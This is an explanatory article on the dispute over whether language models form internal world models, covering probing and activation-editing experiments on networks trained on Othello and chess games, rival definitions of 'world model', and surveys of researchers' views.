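# The dispute over whether language models build internal world models

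## The dispute and the terms needed to follow it

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Since 2022 researchers have disagreed about what the network acquires when it learns to predict well. Some think it builds an internal world model, which is structure inside the network that represents the states of whatever the text describes and how those states change. Others think it learns surface statistics, which are regularities in which words occur together, and that these allow fairly accurate prediction without any representation of what the words are about.

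A small, concrete version of the dispute is whether a network trained only on records of Othello games keeps track of the board. Each record is a list of squares, such as "E3 D3 C5". The network is not told the rules or that the squares form an eight-by-eight grid. Yet after training on enough games, it continues unfinished lists with moves that are almost always legal.

Whether a move is legal in Othello depends on the position. The new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs against another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. After black's E3 and white's D3, white holds D3, D4 and D5, and black holds E3, E4 and E5. Black may now play C5, since that traps D5 against E5, though the list of moves so far mentions neither square. A program that tracked the board could immediately determine that C5 is legal. Without tracking the board, it would have to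 rely on other regularities, such as C5 often following those two moves, and it would need a great many of them forty moves into a game, when almost every list is new.

Kenneth Li, whose group trained such a network (Othello-GPT) in 2022, illustrated the puzzle with a parable in his essay for The Gradient, *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?* (2023). A crow outside a window hears two friends call out their Othello moves. After a while it calls legal moves of its own, and nobody can say how. One friend then finds two kinds of birdseed on the windowsill, laid out like the current position. The other rearranges the seeds while the crow is distracted, and the crow's next call is legal only on the rearranged board. Finding the seeds and moving them correspond to the two main experimental techniques in this field.

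The answer matters most when conditions change, because high scores on familiar inputs can hide weaknesses. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell describes a network that learned to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It did well on photographs like those in its training set, partly because malignant lesions there more often had a ruler beside them. "Ruler, therefore malignant" is a heuristic, a local rule that is often right but is not the general rule of the domain. Another network had mastered the video game Breakout, but its play collapsed when researchers shifted the paddle by a few pixels.

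### Looking inside a network

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4's tokenizer, which splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". In the Othello network, each square's name is one token. Training begins with random parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes. The network receives a sequence such as "The cat is on the" and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then compares this prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The objective measures only this error, not whether the text is true or what it describes. The procedure repeats over billions of steps.

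Between input and output, the network computes long lists of numbers called activations. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds something to it. If the vector at the token "D3" begins as (0.2, −1.0, 0.5) and a layer adds (0, 1.5, 0), the next layer reads (0.2, 0.5, 0.5). Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries. Layers can also bring in information from earlier positions, so the vector at "it" can come to reflect the noun that "it" refers to. A network that tracked an Othello board would have to encode the state of the board in its activations.

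A probe is a small separate model that researchers train to predict some property from the activations, such as whether E4 is black, white or empty. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For E4, it would compute one such sum for each of the three answers and choose the answer with the largest sum. A nonlinear probe has at least one more layer of computation, so it can detect more complex encodings. For example, if a square is black exactly when one of two activations is on and the other is off, a small nonlinear probe can capture that rule, but no weighted sum of the two activations can. A property is decodable if a probe can predict it successfully on inputs the probe was not trained on.

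The extra power makes a probe's success harder to interpret. In *Language Models as World Models*, a talk at an MIT summer course, Andreas (2024) explained that his group limited its probes to a single matrix because a deep network might itself learn to work out the situation from the text, and its success would then be little evidence about the language model. Linear probes greatly reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. When the activation vector is long enough, some weighted sum of its entries may match a simple fact about the input by chance, so a probe's score needs a comparison, such as the score of the same probe on a network with random parameters.

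For properties that come as numbers, like a city's latitude, the usual score is R-squared, the share of the variation that the predictions account for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y-\hat{y})^2}{\sum (y-\bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y$ is the true value, $\hat{y}$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average of the true values. For example, three cities at latitudes 10, 20 and 60 have an average latitude of 30. Guessing 30 every time produces squared errors of 400, 100 and 900, or 1,400 in all. A probe that predicts 14, 22 and 54 produces squared errors of 16, 4 and 36, or 56 in all, so its R-squared is 1 − 56/1,400 = 0.96. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the probe does no better than guessing the average. A bad probe can score below 0 on new data.

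Decoding shows that information is present in a network's activations, but not that the network uses it, since later layers might ignore the part of the vector that holds it. A second technique, intervention, tests for use. Researchers edit the activations in the middle of a computation and check whether the output changes to match the edit. The classic example predates the current dispute. In 2017, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a single neuron whose activation tracked whether the review was favourable. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) recounts that the network wrote negative continuations when the researchers fixed that neuron at zero and positive ones when they fixed it at one. Intervening can be harder in a transformer, because several layers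 may write to the residual stream and restore what the experimenter changed.

### Projection of the world, or retrieval

The sentiment neuron made a strong impression at OpenAI. Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and then its chief scientist, cited it in March 2023 in a conversation with the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, the day after the release of GPT-4. He said that a network that predicts the next word seems only to learn statistical correlations, but that to compress them really well it has to learn something about the process that produced the text. The transcript *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023) quotes him as saying that "this text is actually a projection of the world". NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023), the host's account of the talk, reports the same claim in nearly the same words. On this view, a network that gets better at prediction gains a more accurate understanding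 of people, their motives and their situations. Sutskever's example was a detective novel whose last page reads "that person's name is", where predicting the next word means working out who committed the crime.

Andreas offers a more careful version. A story comes about when a world passes through a series of states and somebody describes them. The reliable way to continue the story, and perhaps the only one, is to infer the world's present state, simulate what happens next and describe the result. Millière and Buckner make a related point about economy with the sequence 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, which takes less space to store as "the primes" than as a list.

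These are good arguments that a world model would help with prediction, but they don't show whether training produces one. A network that always named the suspect with the most suspicious dialogue would beat chance on detective novels without inferring anything about the murder.

The opposing camp's slogan, according to Mitchell, is "approximate retrieval". The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, attribute the success of language models mostly to recovering near matches from a vast stock of memorised text. LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning went further and wrote that "a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". LeCun considers world models important but complains that current systems lack them. In a 2022 passage that *Beyond World Models* (2025) reprints, he suggests that they may be what lets humans and animals learn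 so much faster than machines. The psychologist Gary Marcus's objection concerns meaning. In *Muddles about Models*, he responded to evidence that a language model's activations correlate with places and dates by writing that "correlations aren't causal, semantic models".

The extreme case of retrieval is a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, now called Blockhead. Its programmers had stored a sensible reply to every possible question. It would converse like an adult, but most philosophers agree that it would have no intelligence at all. Millière and Buckner treat the claim that language models are Blockheads as a null hypothesis, and they think the evidence refutes it. They also warn sceptics against what they call the Redescription Fallacy, which is to deny that a system has a capacity because of a true description of its parts that leaves open what those parts do when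 suitably organised. A model that only predicts tokens could still have a world model, just as a piano can produce harmony even though it is only hammers striking strings.

Mitchell lists a possibility between the two poles, which is that the networks may have learned heuristics like the ruler rule, only far more of them. That would be neither memorisation nor a world model. Andreas expected a mixture of shallow tricks and some deeper modelling, and told his audience that the picture was very messy.

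Researchers were divided from the start. In May and June 2022, a few months before the Othello results, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues polled people who work on natural language processing, the field that builds and studies such models, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They asked whether a model trained only on text could, given enough data and computation, "understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". The target group was 327 respondents with at least two recent publications in the field. Of those who took a side, 51 per cent agreed, close to the 49 per cent that respondents had predicted on average. Agreement was 61 per cent among respondents in the United States and 31 per cent among those in Europe. It rose to 67 per cent overall for models that also learn from images or other sensory data. Only 36 per cent thought that tests made of text alone could measure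 understanding.

*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a later poll, with 303 complete responses collected between November 2024 and January 2025 from several fields, including neuroscience and cognitive science. When asked which qualities on a list current systems lacked, 36 per cent of respondents ticked understanding. Højer and colleagues interpret this as a change since 2022, but the comparison is weak. The earlier question concerned a possible future model, the samples differ, and respondents who left a box unticked did not necessarily think that systems had that quality. For example, 47 per cent did not tick embodiment, which a chatbot plainly lacks. About 29 per cent agreed that the systems of the day were intelligent. Neither poll asked about world models, and both predate the systems in use in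 late 2026.

Individual views have shifted too. Sutskever later said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people". That is compatible with his 2023 claim but weakens it somewhat, since good generalisation is much of what a world model is supposed to provide. On the sceptical side, Tenenbaum (2026), a cognitive scientist writing in *Daedalus*, still counts world modelling among the abilities outside language, and concludes that language alone will not be enough to build thinking machines.

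### Rival definitions

Part of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. Millière and Buckner report that in machine learning the term often means "internal representations that simulate aspects of the external world", including its causal workings. They add that there is no standard test for whether a system has a world model. Mitchell similarly describes world models as compressed models that capture causal structure and that one can run to get predictions.

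Under a second definition, which Mitchell quotes from the AI literature, a world model consists of representations that preserve the causal structure of the environment as far as the agent's tasks require. Quite limited models can qualify, since a network that only has to produce legal Othello moves need not represent who is winning. The cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul set a stricter standard, defining world models as "structure-preserving, behaviorally efficacious representations" of entities, relations and processes, in a form that is efficient to compute with. The structure therefore has to match the world and affect what the system does, and using it must not take too much computation.

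Li, Viégas and Wattenberg wanted criteria that an experimenter could check. They had watched heated arguments in which it was unclear what people were arguing about. Their definition has three ingredients besides the network, and Othello shows what each one is. The world $W$ is the game in progress. An observation function $\alpha$ turns it into the network's input, the list of moves. The first part of the network, $f_1$, turns the list into activations, and the remaining part, $f_2$, turns the activations into a prediction. The candidate model $M$ is the board, 64 squares that are each black, white or empty. The activations contain a world model if a simple function $g$ (a linear probe, for example) and a simple function $\varphi_1$ from the game to its board satisfy

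$$\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$$

In other words, reading the board from the network's activations after it has processed the move list gives the same result as reading it directly from the game. In practice, a good approximation is enough. Without the simplicity requirement, the definition would be empty, because one could choose any function $g$ and call its output a model.

Li and colleagues then add conditions that exclude trivial cases. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function can extract it straight from the input. Which Othello squares are occupied fails this condition, since they are the four starting squares plus every square in the list of moves. The colours are harder to extract, because discs keep flipping. A world model is *emergent* only if no equally simple function can extract it from the output. This excludes sentiment found inside a network trained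 to report sentiment. A world model is *causal* if its content predicts some varying aspect of what the network does, as the sentiment neuron did for the tone of reviews. It is *local* if all this holds only for some inputs, which Li and colleagues suspect is the most anyone will find in a general-purpose language model.

This definition concerns what is inside the network, so perfect performance isn't enough to meet it. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a stored table and have no model of the game. The definition also requires the network to represent the current state, but not to work out what an action would lead to, which Li and colleagues left for future work. A network could therefore meet all their criteria and still fall short of Mitchell's definition, which requires a model that can be run to predict such outcomes. This difference is often why researchers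 disagree about whether the same probe has found a world model.

### From look-up table to simulator

Andreas proposes asking which questions a model can answer and how much work it leaves to its user, rather than treating the matter as yes or no. His running example is the solar system. The table combines the cases in his talk with those in Mitchell's account of his scheme.

| Kind of model | Questions it can answer | Questions beyond it |
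|---|---|---|
| Look-up table | Those whose answers are already in it | Everything else |
| Map | Which planet is largest? How much farther from the Sun is Saturn than Mercury? | Where will the planets be in three weeks? |
| Orrery, a mechanical model with a crank | When will the planets next line up? How long until the next eclipse? | What if Earth and Mars swapped places? |
| Simulator that computes gravitational forces | How would Earth's orbit change if the Sun were five per cent heavier? | Whatever its physics or starting data leave out |

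Each step up requires more to build and use. A map is easy to make and read. An orrery needs a craftsman to build it and someone to crank it to the right starting point. Its gears also fix the orbits, so modeling different ones means taking the machine apart. A simulator can model different orbits, but it needs computers and a full specification of the initial conditions.

In August 2024 Andreas placed language models somewhere between maps and orreries during ordinary text generation, and higher on that scale when they could use tools or write out intermediate steps. Mitchell mostly agreed. She compared the spatial patterns in word statistics to maps, and a model's tracking of who is doing what in a story to an orrery, but she knew of little evidence for anything like a causal simulator. She also argued that the analogy hides a difficulty, because maps and orreries are useful to someone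 who can read them. If a network contains a map, another part of the network has to read it, and nobody understands well how that works in machines or in brains.

### The other meaning of "world model"

The term "world model" also refers to things that engineers build on purpose. The idea goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed that the mind carries small-scale models of reality and uses them to anticipate events. Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* compares the machine equivalent to a snow globe inside the system, which the system can use to try out a decision before acting. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from the results of its own actions, a world model is usually a component that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and its designers know where it is because they built it in.

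Companies now sell world models as products. World Labs' *Renderers, Simulators, Planners, and the Loop That Connects Them* (2026) sorts them by function. A simulator outputs a faithful state of the world that people and programs can compute with. A renderer outputs pixels for human eyes, and World Labs, which makes one itself, concedes that it produces "what a viewer would see, not what is". The buildings in a generated drone shot may look flawless but stop fitting together when someone tries to drive between them. Li and colleagues point out that a network built as a world model in this engineering sense need not contain a world model in their sense. The dispute over language models concerns their sense of the term, an internal structure that nobody designed and that may have formed during training.

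### Standards of evidence

Six tests have come to carry most of the argument.

- *Decoding:* a simple probe can read the state of the domain from the activations.
- *Causal use:* editing the decoded state changes the output as the edit predicts.
- *Compactness:* the network follows something like the domain's general rules, and not a large collection of heuristics.
- *Comparison with word statistics:* the structure goes beyond what simple counts of which words occur together already contain.
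- *Consistency:* the network treats all histories that lead to one state alike, and histories that lead to different states differently.
- *Transfer:* what the network learned carries over to a neighbouring problem, as Newton's laws carried over from planets to cannonballs and Kepler's did not, the comparison in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025).

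## Reading and editing the board inside a network trained on Othello

Othello's flipping rule makes the board hard to recover from a list of moves, because a single move can flip discs in up to eight directions. In the game that begins E3, D3, C5, black's move to C5 flips D5 and also D4, which lies on the diagonal between C5 and E3. D4 was black at the start, turned white when white played D3, and is black again after three moves. D4 never appears in a list of moves because it is one of the four central squares that already hold discs when play begins. A network that only recorded who had played where would often get the colours wrong.

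### Training on lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) built Othello-GPT, a small transformer with eight layers and a 512-number vector at each position in the input sequence. It has 25 million parameters, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square that a player can fill.

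The researchers trained one version of the network on 20 million synthetic games, in which a program picked legal moves at random. They trained another, the championship version, on four-fifths of a set of about 140,000 games between human experts. They then gave each version unfinished games from outside its training set and checked whether its top choice for the next move was legal. The synthetic version chose an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time and the championship version 5.17 per cent, compared with 93.29 per cent for a network with random parameters. The championship version had fewer than a hundredth as many games to learn from, so the gap between the two trained versions doesn't show that expert games are worse for learning the rules.

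Memorised games could not explain the low error rate. Li and colleagues trained another network on 20 million games, none of which opened with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves. That removed a quarter of the game tree, but the network still chose an illegal move only 0.02 per cent of the time.

### Probing for black, white and empty

The group then looked for the board in the activations. For each layer, they trained 64 probes, one per square, to classify the square as black, white or empty from the 512 numbers at the latest move. For each combination, the table gives the error rate at the best layer.

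| Network | Linear probes | Nonlinear probes |
|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on synthetic games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47 per cent of the time. The linear probes did better than that, but training the network improved them by only about six points. It improved the nonlinear probes, which had one hidden layer, far more. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in an essentially nonlinear form.

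Each of the 64 nonlinear probes has a vector associated with its square. In an essay in The Gradient, Li reduced these vectors to three dimensions and joined the squares that are neighbours on the board, which produced a shape like a cloth draped over a ball. The result is suggestive, but the probes for the random network also produced a jumbled version of the grid, so some of the geometry comes from the moves themselves.

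Any claim that a property is decodable therefore has to specify the class of probes. In these results, probes with a hidden layer could decode the black-and-white board, but linear probes could hardly do so.

### The objection that the probe does the work

That difference gave sceptics a reason to doubt the result. Mitchell explains in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that the 2022 paper did not impress her, for much the same reason that Andreas limited his own probes to a single matrix. The activations might contain only a compressed copy of the move list, from which a sufficiently powerful nonlinear probe could learn to reconstruct the board. The 1.7 per cent figure would then reflect what the probe had learned rather than what the network had. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, still attaches this caution to the original result.

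The worry is older than Othello-GPT. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that if activations preserve all the information in the input, an expressive enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. They also proposed a way to measure the problem. Their example was part-of-speech tagging, where a probe reads the activations of a language model called ELMo and labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, using 45 labels. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might have label 17 in every sentence. The language model has no reason to encode these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

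$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real grammatical tags and 71.2 per cent on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered its accuracy on the real tags.

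Pimentel and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), agreed that probes need baselines but objected to this design because a control task gives each word a single label, whereas in real language a word such as "love" can be a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. The best model for a control task simply memorises the labels, so the task is a poor stand-in for language. It is also an imperfect stand-in for Othello, where the concern is that the probe computes the board rather than memorising labels.

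The network with random parameters is a more direct check. Its activations preserve some information about the moves, yet the nonlinear probes still got about a quarter of the squares wrong. A probe of this size evidently can't replay the game from that information. This makes the strongest version of the objection unlikely, but leaves a weaker version in which the trained network works out most of the board and the probe works out the rest.

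### "Mine" and "yours"

The weaker version turned out to be right, and how it was right strengthened the case for a world model. Neel Nanda, then working independently, reanalysed the network that Li's group had released and found that it does encode the board linearly, though not in terms of black and white pieces. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) published the full analysis in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Wattenberg had also co-written the original study.

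Othello-GPT predicts the moves of both players. If every disc changed colour and the turn passed to the other player, the same moves would be legal, so the useful fact about a disc for predicting legal moves is whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is. Nanda and his co-authors relabelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from that player's point of view. Linear probes then reached 99.6 per cent accuracy at the best layer. With the original colour labels, linear probes peaked at 75.0 per cent and nonlinear ones at 98.7 per cent. Guessing the most likely contents of each square at each point in the game would score 61.8 per cent.

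Simple algebra shows why the labels mattered so much. For an occupied square, let $s$ be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be +1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. If +1 also stands for black and −1 for white, the disc's colour is the product $st$.

| Disc belongs to | To move | $s$ | $t$ | Colour, $st$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move | Black | +1 | +1 | +1 (black) |
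| Player to move | White | +1 | −1 | −1 (white) |
| Opponent | Black | −1 | +1 | −1 (white) |
| Opponent | White | −1 | −1 | +1 (black) |

Suppose a linear probe reads the colour by computing $as + bt + k$, with a positive result meaning black and a negative result meaning white. The results in the first and last rows must both be positive, so their sum, $(a + b + k) + (-a - b + k) = 2k$, must be positive. The results in the middle rows must both be negative, so their sum, $(a - b + k) + (-a + b + k) = 2k$, must be negative. Since $2k$ can't be both positive and negative, no choice of $a$, $b$ and $k$ works.

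A hidden layer removes the difficulty, because $st = |s + t| - 1$ for these values, and two hidden units can compute an absolute value. The nonlinear probes could therefore have succeeded by combining two facts the network had already computed, without replaying any of the game.

The same reasoning explains the middling score of the linear black-and-white probes. About 53 per cent of the squares in the original data were empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest at random would be right about 76 per cent of the time, close to what the linear probes achieved.

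Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own networks and found the same pattern. Their linear probes reached 99.5 per cent accuracy for "mine" and "yours" but 75.8 per cent for black and white. *MetaOthello* (2026) extends the result to networks trained on variants of the game, including some that learned more than one variant at once.

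To test how much of the 99 per cent requires tracking flips, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a predictor that had no access to the network. Its input was a summary of the moves, including which player had placed each disc and how long ago, and it never simulated a flip. It still classified about 80 per cent of squares correctly. The linear black-and-white probe scored lower, at 74 per cent, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" closed 92 per cent of the gap between the predictor's score and a perfect one. A summary that approximated flips with rules of thumb would be a stronger baseline, as Garg acknowledges. Even so, this comparison is the most informative version of the decoding result, because the move list does not record flips.

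Nanda and colleagues also found some evidence of how the network builds the board. Some of its attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier moves, attend only to the current player's past moves, and others only to the opponent's. Linear probes could also detect which discs the latest move had flipped. A program would use that information to update the previous board one move at a time, but a transformer with eight layers can't perform sixty updates in a row. They found this result unexpected and did not claim to know the network's full procedure.

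They also argued that a failed linear probe may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong labels. Their example is a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. It represents distance nonlinearly, but it is a linear representation of squared distance, which appears in Newton's law of gravitation.

### Editing the board

To test whether the network uses its internal board to predict moves, researchers change one disc on that board, disturbing as little else as possible, and check whether the network now predicts the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

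Li and colleagues did this with their nonlinear probes, in the following steps.

1. They gave the network an unfinished game and let it compute as far as a chosen layer. Starting at the fourth worked best.
2. They took the activations at the latest move, read the board $B$ from them with the probes, and chose a target board $B'$ that differed in one square.
3. They adjusted the activations, but not the network or the probes, until the probes read $B'$.
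4. They let the next layer compute. It still drew on information that they had not edited and partly undid the change, so they repeated the adjustment at every layer up to the last.
5. They compared the network's predictions with the moves that are legal on $B'$.

The third step uses gradient descent, the same method that trains networks. If $x$ is the vector of activations, $p(x)$ the board that the probes read from it, and $\mathcal{L}$ a measure of how far that reading is from $B'$, each small adjustment is

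$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step.

To score an edit, they counted the legal moves on $B'$, took that number of the network's top predictions, and added up the legal moves it missed and the illegal moves it included. If $B'$ has ten legal moves and the network's top ten contain nine of them, the score is two errors, one for the missed legal move and one for the illegal move in its place. The network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors against $B'$ without the edit and 0.12 after it. Because errors come in pairs, an average of 0.12 means that at most about 6% of cases contained a mistake.

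The group also chose 1,000 target boards that no legal game can reach, such as boards with two separate blocks of discs. The average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is probably the strongest evidence in the paper, because no list of moves leads to such a board, so the network can't have been continuing lists that resembled ones in its training data. The later layers had to derive the legal moves from the edited contents of the squares.

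There was still some reason for caution, because gradient descent is powerful enough to find odd activations that happen to produce the desired reading. The linear encoding allowed a much simpler edit. Each probe for "mine" corresponds to a direction in the activation space, and Nanda and colleagues simply added a multiple of that direction $v$ to the activations at each layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

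For example, if an activation is (1, −2) and the "mine" direction is (0.6, 0.8), multiplying the matching entries and adding gives 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, which a probe would read as "yours". Adding two times the direction to the activation produces (2.2, −0.4). The same calculation then gives 1.32 − 0.32 = +1, which the probe would read as "mine". The actual vectors have 512 entries, but the operation is the same.

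| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour, gradient method | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Same, on boards no legal game reaches | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's colour, vector addition | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc, vector addition | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Vector addition, second half of the game only | 1.99 | 0.11 |

The simple method worked at least as well as the elaborate one. It also removed most of the objection about probe strength, because adding one vector is too simple an operation to do much of the network's computation for it.

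### What an edit can and cannot show

A successful edit shows that the network's output depends on the edited activations in a way that follows the rules of the game. To map this dependence, Li and colleagues edited each disc on a board in turn and recorded how much the edit changed the probability of a given move. In the network trained on synthetic games, the discs that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other discs mattered too, as one would expect if it had also learned some strategy.

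Hazineh and colleagues also showed that a probe can decode information that the network does not use. Their smallest network had a single layer and a single attention head, and its top choice was legal about 95 per cent of the time. Linear probes could read most of the board from its activations, but editing the board did not steer its predictions. A network with four layers did respond to edits. In the eight-layer network, edits worked in the middle layers but had no effect in the last two, where the probes were near their most accurate. The network has probably used the board state by then, so the copy left in the residual stream no longer affects its predictions. A failed edit at one layer therefore doesn't show that the network never uses the property.

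A successful edit doesn't show that the network uses only the board. If the network always worked out the board before the legal moves, its predictions should never be right until it has finished working out the board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, the predictions were sometimes right before the network had done so, and increasingly often towards the end of the game. This held even when they looked only at the squares needed to establish which moves were legal. Late in the game, most squares are full and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move, so a cruder rule may be good enough. Edits still worked in these positions, which suggests that the network combines the board with one or more shortcuts.

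An edit also leaves some doubt about what the edited direction represents. The legal moves reveal a good deal about the position, so a network could in principle represent only those moves, and a probe could reconstruct much of the board from them. An edit to the "board" would then be an edit to the list of moves. The order of the computation counts against this, because for most of the first half of a game, the complete board is readable at an earlier layer than the one where the predictions become correct.

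Editing the board does not reveal how the network computed it. Whether the network applies something like the general flipping rule or many local heuristics, the second half of the computation would respond to the edit in the same way.

### How researchers received the results

The 2022 paper immediately drew admiring posts from Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain team, according to *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*. In his letter *Does AI Understand the World*, Ng called the work "a compelling demonstration that LLMs build world models" and said he was comfortable with the claim that they understand the world to some extent. Ng's claims go further than the experiment, which used a model with 60 tokens and one task, for which tracking the board is extremely useful. Li and colleagues left open whether the result would carry over to natural language.

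Mitchell changed her mind because of the linear probes. She and several collaborators tried and failed to disprove the claims of Nanda and his co-authors, which left her more impressed. She accepts that the network's activations capture something about the game that is causal and relevant to its task, but not that this amounts to a world model in her sense, which would also have to be abstract and efficient to use. She cites a 2024 study that describes the network's method as a bag of heuristics. Othello has since become a common test case for other standards, with less favorable results in the transfer tests of *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025).

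## Replications with chess, mazes and pretrained language models

Most of the Othello evidence comes from networks trained on random games. In such games every legal move is equally likely, so the best possible prediction is the list of legal moves, and working out that list requires knowing the state of the board. People, however, write and play games with purposes and habits, and a network can predict a good deal from the habits alone. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, reports that Nanda's group tried its edits on the Othello network trained on human games and got poor results. Networks may therefore form a usable board only when trained on millions of random games, in which case the Othello results would be weak evidence about language models.

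### Chess without a probe

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test on humanGames a year before Othello-GPT. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, they trained a 12-layer transformer on 200,000 good-quality chess games, writing each move as two squares. For example, "f1b5" moves the piece on f1 to b5. Each square is one token, so the researchers could give the network the first square of a move and have it predict the second. If a bishop is on f1 and the network predicts "g1", it has probably lost track of the piece, since bishops don't move sideways. If it predicts "g2" when one of its own pawns is there, it has probably lost track of the pawn. This method needs no probe, so it avoids the argument about how much the probe itself computes.

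After 51 to 100 moves of an unseen game, the network named a legal destination for the piece the player moved next 97.7 per cent of the time, and for other movable pieces 91.9 per cent of the time. The difference suggests that part of the accuracy came from learning which moves people tend to play. A network trained on only 15,000 games scored 74.0 and 65.5 per cent on the same two measures.

In a variant, Toshniwal and colleagues added the piece's letter to 15 per cent of the training moves, so that they could end a prompt with "N" and see which square the network gave for a knight. It gave the square of a movable piece of the right type at least 99.6 per cent of the time. These are good results, but they concern only the network's outputs and don't show how it computes them.

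### Probing and editing with human games

Karvonen examined the internals of networks with 8 and 16 layers, which he had trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess, about 120 times as many as in the Othello championship set. The networks read and predicted one character at a time, in a notation where "Nf3" means that a knight moves to f3. The notation usually leaves out where the knight came from, so the network has to infer which square is now empty. The larger network's moves were legal 99.8 per cent of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because in a sample of 100 games, all had diverged from the training data by the tenth turn.

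Linear probes classified each square as empty or as holding one of twelve kinds of piece, six for each player. They were 99.6 per cent accurate on the larger network and 74.7 per cent accurate on one with random parameters. A tougher comparison would be a chess version of Garg's predictor, which records where pieces landed without simulating the game. It might do quite well, since a move such as "Nf3" gives both the piece and the square it lands on.

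Karvonen edited the network's activations by subtracting the probe vector of a piece that the network was about to move, without changing the text of the game. He then sampled five moves in each of 5,000 positions and checked whether they were legal on a board without that piece.

| Network | Legal without the piece, before the edit | Legal without the piece, after the edit | Legal on the original board, after the edit |
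|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 41.0% | 90.4% | 81.8% |
| 16 layers | 40.5% | 92.0% | 85.4% |

This is an easier test than changing the colour of an Othello disc, because most moves by other pieces stay legal when one piece disappears. A network that merely stopped proposing moves with the deleted piece would therefore score well. The last column shows that the larger network did more than this, since at least 6.6 per cent of its moves (92.0 minus 85.4) were legal only with the piece gone, such as a queen moving to the square where a pawn had stood. The network must sometimes have treated the deleted piece's square as empty. The edits were somewhat messy, and in one example the remaining pawns became less distinct on the internal board.

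Human games, unlike random ones, also involve players of different strengths. A probe could tell games by players rated below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050 with 90.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.3 per cent for a probe of a network with random parameters. Karvonen took the average difference in activations between strong and weak games and added it to the network's activations. In games that began with 20 random moves, the network's win rate against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish rose from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent. His explanation is that a random opening looks like weak play, so the network predicts weak moves. Consistent with this, the skill probe classified 99.4 per cent of games with random openings as low-skill.

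A model therefore doesn't need to train on random games to form a board representation that can be decoded and edited to change its moves. But Karvonen changed the game, the amount of data and the source of the data, so his result doesn't explain why edits worked poorly on the model trained on championship Othello games. He suspected that the Othello dataset was too small.

### A chess study that disagrees

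*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) reached a much less favourable conclusion. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 chess networks with 86 million parameters each, some on random games and others on curated ones, including Karvonen's Lichess games. An adversary playing white, using only legal moves, tried to provoke an illegal reply, and succeeded at least once against every network. The strongest attack was to play the move after which the network gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. It succeeded 97 per cent of the time against a network trained on ten million random games.

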